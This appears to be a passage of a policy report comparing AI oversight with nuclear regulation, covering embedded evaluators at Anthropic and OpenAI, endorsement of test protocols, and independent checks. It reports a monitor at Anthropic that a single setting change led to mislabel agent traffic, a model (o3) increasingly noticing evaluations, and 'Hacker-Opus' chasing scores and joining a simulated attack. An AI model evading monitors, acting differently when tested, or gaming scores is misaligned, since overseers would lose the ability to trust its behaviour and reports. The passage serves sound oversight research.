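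Both companies then negotiated their own terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they initially sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic became more flexible. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff can talk to the METR team much as they would to colleagues, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

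OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It calls them embedded assessors, and it gave each one a different task.

| Evaluator and host | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Examine the company's risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
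| METR at OpenAI | Assess alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff to interview and can withhold some information |
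| Transluce at OpenAI | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish results |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes much closer to the September promise. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs permission to publish.

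OpenAI's assessors will see source code, training data, unreleased models and other internal material that outsiders rarely see. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the programme gives much less access than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that she thought only two of the four could interview employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

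Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the programme did not meet Altman's earlier pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that the company controls much of what the assessors can investigate. Both criticisms are fair, though an assessor with a narrow task and the right records could still find a serious fault. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found several new weaknesses.

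Evaluators can also depend financially on the developers they assess. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture, which already had a joint business group with Anthropic, does not appear to meet that condition.

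Interviews also depend on employees feeling free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak up and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

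## Which nuclear lessons apply to AI regulators

Researchers have used nuclear history to think about AI since at least 2015. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Many concern bombs, arms treaties or the IAEA, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Comparisons with the domestic regulation of nuclear power are newer and more optimistic. Researchers who make them treat the NRC as a possible blueprint and want AI regulators to have deep technical expertise. Some of this optimism may come from how Hatz chose the works. Each had to engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI, which probably excluded critics who thought the comparison useless.

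Several critics whom Hatz cites think AI and nuclear technology are too different. Klyman and Piliero object that AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology. Stewart points out that AI is digital and hard to detect, and Sepasspour points out that its development is fast and uncertain.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, answer part of this by comparing AI with power plants instead of weapons. In both industries, a rare accident could do more damage than any company could pay for. They also fear that AI developers could repeat the "strategic overlooking" of unwelcome knowledge that other researchers found in Japan before Fukushima, especially when companies use their most advanced models internally. But they concede that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear. The comparison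 also does not answer the objection about speed or make AI easier to measure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that an "IAEA for AI" could copy the institution without "its epistemic foundation". Nobody can measure a model's tendency to deceive in the way an inspector can weigh uranium.

### Reactor physics and model behaviour

Engineers understand reactor physics far better than anyone understands how AI models behave. In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts combine the failure rates of a nuclear plant's pumps, valves and generators, but nobody can list an AI model's parts and say how often each one fails. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that reasoning from components does not fully carry over to AI, because a model's behaviour can change qualitatively when developers enlarge it, train it further or change its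 instructions.

AI developers also lack a long operating record. If a system runs for *n* years without an accident, regulators can be 95% confident only that its accident rate is below about 3/*n* per year. Suppose five developers each ran highly capable models for three years without a catastrophe. Regulators could rule out only rates above 3/15, or one catastrophe every five years per developer. If 95 reactors ran for ten years without a meltdown, regulators could rule out rates above 3/950, or about one every 317 years per reactor. Even that limit is far above the usual estimates for American plants, so nuclear analysts need data on component failures. The calculation also assumes a constant accident rate, which is doubtful when developers keep replacing their models.

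Many reactors share a design, so when an operator in South Carolina found cracked nozzles in 2001, the NRC knew which other plants to ask. Operators also report equipment failures to a shared database. AI developers keep much of their technical work secret and compete for the same customers, so they have less reason to tell one another what went wrong. There are only a few developers, so a small agency could inspect them all, but it would have few companies to compare and would depend heavily on each one's cooperation.

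These differences make it much harder for an AI regulator to judge how safe a model is. They matter less when the regulator checks whether a developer did what it claimed, such as running a test or monitoring its agents, because the regulator can find out from logs and witnesses. Nuclear regulators' methods for checking facts therefore apply better to AI than their methods for judging risk.

### Principles before rules

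*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to regulate AI before regulators understand it well. Governments would first require developers to follow broad principles, such as keeping risks to an acceptable level. Regulators would watch closely how developers did this, build their own expertise and gradually write more specific rules. American nuclear regulators instead started with specific rules that their in-house experts had developed, and later added a more principle-based approach.

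How detailed requirements should be also depends on the subject. Schuett and colleagues think regulators can already be specific about what information developers must report. They would keep requirements for model evaluations general because no best practice exists yet. Security requirements fall in between, since national security agencies already know a lot about protecting valuable secrets.

The proposal assumes that regulators can judge a company's safety practices much more easily than they can specify them, which is often true. But Japan's NSC staff only had to judge the utilities' tsunami method, and they accepted it because its estimated wave heights were about twice those of past tsunamis. A regulator without the knowledge to write a good rule may also be unable to recognise a bad method. Schuett and colleagues warn of industry capture and call for regulators to build expertise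 urgently. Until they do, a government that adopts principles could approve whatever developers propose.

### Endorsing a developers' protocol

The NRC's endorsement process shows where an AI regulator would need expertise. Suppose a law requires developers to ensure an acceptably low risk that their models help a non-expert make a biological weapon, but does not name a test. A trade association of AI developers writes one, in which each developer's staff spend 20 hours trying to get the best possible answers from their model to 200 confidential questions, and another AI model grades the answers. If the model gets fewer than 50% right, the developer can treat the risk as low.

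If a new AI agency followed the NRC's steps, it would handle the protocol like this:

1. **Drafting.** The developers' engineers write the protocol. They are well placed to do it because they know which techniques get the most out of their own models.
2. **Review.** A technical lead at the agency writes a short draft guide that endorses the protocol with exceptions. Other offices and the agency's lawyers check it.
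3. **Comment.** The public has 30 to 60 days to respond. Developers will almost certainly comment. Biologists, universities and nonprofit evaluators might too, but some evaluators depend on developers for access, and people who cannot see the confidential questions can comment only on the procedure.
4. **Endorsement.** The agency answers the comments and issues the guide, and developers can then rely on the protocol.

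The agency could write some useful exceptions just by reading the protocol carefully, but others would require test results of its own.

| Possible exception | What the agency would need |
|---|---|
| Test the version that customers will use, and retest it after further training | A careful reading |
| Keep every attempt, including those the testers discarded | A careful reading |
| Have people check a sample of the AI model's grades | A careful reading |
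| Spend 200 hours on each model instead of 20 | Its own tests, showing that scores keep rising after 20 hours |
| Lower the 50% pass mark | Trials of what non-experts can do with models that score just below it |

Suppose a model passes with a score of 42% after 20 hours of testing. If the agency's testers raised its score to 47% after 40 hours and 58% after 200, the agency could demand longer testing and explain why. Without such results, it could only ask for "sufficient effort", and the developer would largely decide what was sufficient.

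NRC staff could reject NEI's change from "safety" to "safety-related" in 2017 without an experiment because decades of accident analysis helped them see which equipment it would leave out. With NEI 22-05, they accepted the industry's criteria without making any finding on the reasoning behind them. An AI agency that ran no tests would probably have to accept the pass mark in the same way, although it is the most important number in the protocol. Endorsement with exceptions could therefore already improve developers' procedures and record-keeping, but it can improve their risk thresholds only if the regulator can test models itself.

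Following an endorsed protocol might not protect a developer in court. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care by not equipping it with a working radio receiver, although most tugboats did not carry one. The court compared the cost of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo. A court could similarly expect more of an AI developer than its industry's common practice, though usually only after someone had been harmed.

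### When the endorsement should lapse

The NRC normally reviews its guides every ten years, which would be far too slow for many AI tests. Stanford HAI found that models can master a test within months, even when researchers expected it to stay difficult for years. Even if the protocol's questions stayed useful for two years, that would be only a fifth of the NRC's review interval. It would also be shorter than the 29 months between NEI's publication of NEI 22-05 and the NRC's final guide.

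The NRC can review a guide early if someone finds a problem, however, and an instruction to keep records of discarded attempts would stay useful much longer than a set of questions. The agency in the example could therefore endorse the procedure for several years but the questions and pass mark for no more than 12 months. The shorter endorsement would lapse sooner if:

- several models scored so high that the test no longer separated them;
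- a developer had trained a model on the questions;
- a new technique substantially raised the score of a model that had already passed;
- a model gave someone dangerous help that the test should have predicted.

Once a guide lapsed, developers would still have to meet the legal requirement, but they would have to prove that their chosen method worked. This would reverse the NRC's usual practice of keeping a guide in force unless its staff can justify withdrawing it. Developers would have less certainty, but Schuett and colleagues think the few large companies at the frontier can handle that.

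Frequent renewals could also leave the public without a chance to comment. The NRC accepted a revised NEI document on cyber security a week after the date on it, too soon for public comment on the finished text. An AI agency could avoid this by taking comments on the procedure once and then replacing the confidential questions itself, if it had people who could write good ones.

### Figures that developers report

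American nuclear operators calculate their own performance indicators, and Davis-Besse's ratings stayed green until workers found a hole in its reactor vessel head. As a partial counterpart, California requires large AI developers to provide risk summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A regulator could also ask for numbers, such as how often an agent escaped its restricted environment, what share of agents' activity the company monitored, and how quickly staff reviewed alerts. The regulator should define these measures itself, whereas the NRC accepts definitions from NEI. Schuett and colleagues think regulators can do this for reporting requirements, and expect regulators to be less open to industry influence than standards bodies.

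Even an honest developer could report a misleading number. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a pilot in March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Changing a single setting could make the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so that the company was much less likely to monitor it. If 20,000 of 100,000 agent actions were mislabelled and the company monitored all the others, it could report in good faith that it monitored 100% of agents' activity when the true figure was 80%. Self-reported indicators are therefore useful only if somebody outside the company can compare them with the raw logs, and if the regulator keeps checking even after a long run of good numbers.

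### Checking results independently

The NRC's own calculations led it to change its position on cracked welds twice in 2006 and 2007. An AI regulator could rerun a developer's tests, but it has no equivalent of the NRC's software for predicting reactor accidents, which engineers check against experiments. It would have to run the AI model to see how it behaves.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Charnock and colleagues report that during one stage of training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an evaluation rose from 2% to more than 20%. Anthropic's automated tests found no severe misalignment in "Hacker-Opus", a model that pursued high scores for their own sake, although it showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated attack on Hugging Face. A regulator that reran those tests could easily have reached the same wrong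 conclusion.

Independent checking therefore requires different tests as well as different testers. Regulators would also need access to versions of the model saved during training, because bad behaviour can appear partway through and leave no visible trace in the finished model. If they used the developer's AI model to grade the answers, they might repeat its mistakes. The work can also be expensive. METR and Redwood's AI-assisted analysis of the Hugging Face attack cost roughly $400,000 in computing charges, and they could not question the model involved. A regulator with a small budget would have to concentrate on the claims where a mistake would matter most, as NRC staff do.

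### Inspectors inside the companies

Resident inspectors are the nuclear practice that AI developers have come closest to copying. The NRC has had them at every American plant since 1978, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). Schuett and colleagues suggested in 2024 that some AI regulators could work permanently in developers' offices, and developers began to admit private evaluators in 2026. The METR pilot is good evidence that admitting outsiders can work, because METR found a flaw in Anthropic's monitoring that it said was "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the company's systems.

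Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators assess developers continuously, with the same access as employees who do similar work. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and developers could redact only sensitive information. Evaluators would take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and, as the practice matures, to the government. Markus Anderljung helped write both this proposal and the one by Schuett and colleagues, so the agreement between the two proposals is not independent support.

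Embedded evaluators get access to an AI developer through a contract, not through a legal right of entry like the one resident inspectors have at nuclear plants. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish their findings. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress its worst results. To protect trade secrets, Charnock and colleagues also suggest making evaluators wait before joining a developer's competitors. To prevent capture, evaluators would need to wait before joining the developer they had inspected, just as some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before joining a bank they examined.

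A small team of inspectors could not read every record. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents left about 1.2 million entries on message boards. At ten seconds an entry, one person would need about 3,300 hours to read them, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. Inspectors will need AI tools to search such records. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes AI reviewers that would check a company's code and report only possible violations. It acknowledges that inspectors would have to make sure that nobody could manipulate the reviewers and that the reviewers did not sabotage the inspection.

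Inspectors also need specialists who can interpret what they notice. At Davis-Besse, the resident inspectors knew about the clogged filters, but nobody traced the rust to its source. Embedded inspectors will probably help an AI regulator most if the law guarantees their access and the regulator has experts who can follow up on what they find.

### Expertise outside the industry

A French technical institute separate from the nuclear regulator recommended repairing welds at the Flamanville plant that the operator wanted to leave alone. The UK AI Security Institute, universities and nonprofit evaluators could give similar advice on AI, but many of them depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

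Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose in *Regulatory Markets* a new industry to supply this expertise. A government would set the results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these firms but could switch to another, so the firms would compete on cost and efficiency. In one example, which also concerns biological weapons, a government panel of experts would license companies that attack models to find their weaknesses. The companies' methods would have to justify "high confidence" that a model could not help terrorists do more than they already could.

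The main argument for private regulators is that they could attract investors and engineers whom a government could not. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of their customers, but he and Hadfield warn that private regulators might help their clients cheat and that governments might not pay for proper oversight. They cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the Federal Aviation Administration's weak oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

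They also accept that competition would be difficult with only two or three developers. Even with five developers and three private regulators, at least one regulator would have no more than one client unless developers hired several regulators at once. A regulator with a single client would have a strong reason not to offend it. Licensing private regulators would reduce the government's need for expertise but not remove it, because the government would still need experts to judge whether the regulators' methods worked.

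INPO, the closest nuclear example, does not compete for clients, so an operator cannot switch to a more lenient evaluator. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the nuclear industry's self-regulation as unusually effective, partly because operators share a reputation and federal regulators act as a check. AI developers would also share the reputational damage from a major accident, but most governments do not yet have a regulator strong enough to act as that check. Some researchers in Hatz's review propose that private auditors examine companies' security and management, while a public body does the most safety-critical model evaluations. This division seems more suitable for an industry with so few companies, provided the public body can hire people able to do them.

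### New requirements for existing models

Before 2011, Japan's regulator had no legal framework for applying new standards to existing plants, but its successor forced Sendai Unit 1 to shut in 2020 when the operator missed a deadline. The European Commission has a similar power over AI models that pose a serious risk. This power is most useful while the developer still controls the model, because a company can switch off a model running on its own computers but cannot recall every copy that people have downloaded. Hatz cites work by Sastry and colleagues that found no direct nuclear parallel to this problem. For downloadable models, regulators would have to impose their most important requirements before release.

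The NRC's limits on backfitting protect operators that might otherwise have to rebuild parts of plants designed to run for decades. AI developers have a weaker case for the same protection because they replace their models much sooner and could often meet a new requirement in the next model. Retesting a model already in use would also usually be cheaper than rebuilding part of a plant, though withdrawing the model could disrupt customers who depend on it.

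Legal power may not be enough if the regulator is reluctant to use it. Japanese regulators had reason to fear that stricter standards would cast doubt on their past approvals, and an AI agency that had endorsed a weak test would have a similar reason to defend it. Putting an expiry date on endorsements would help, because the agency could let one lapse without admitting a mistake.
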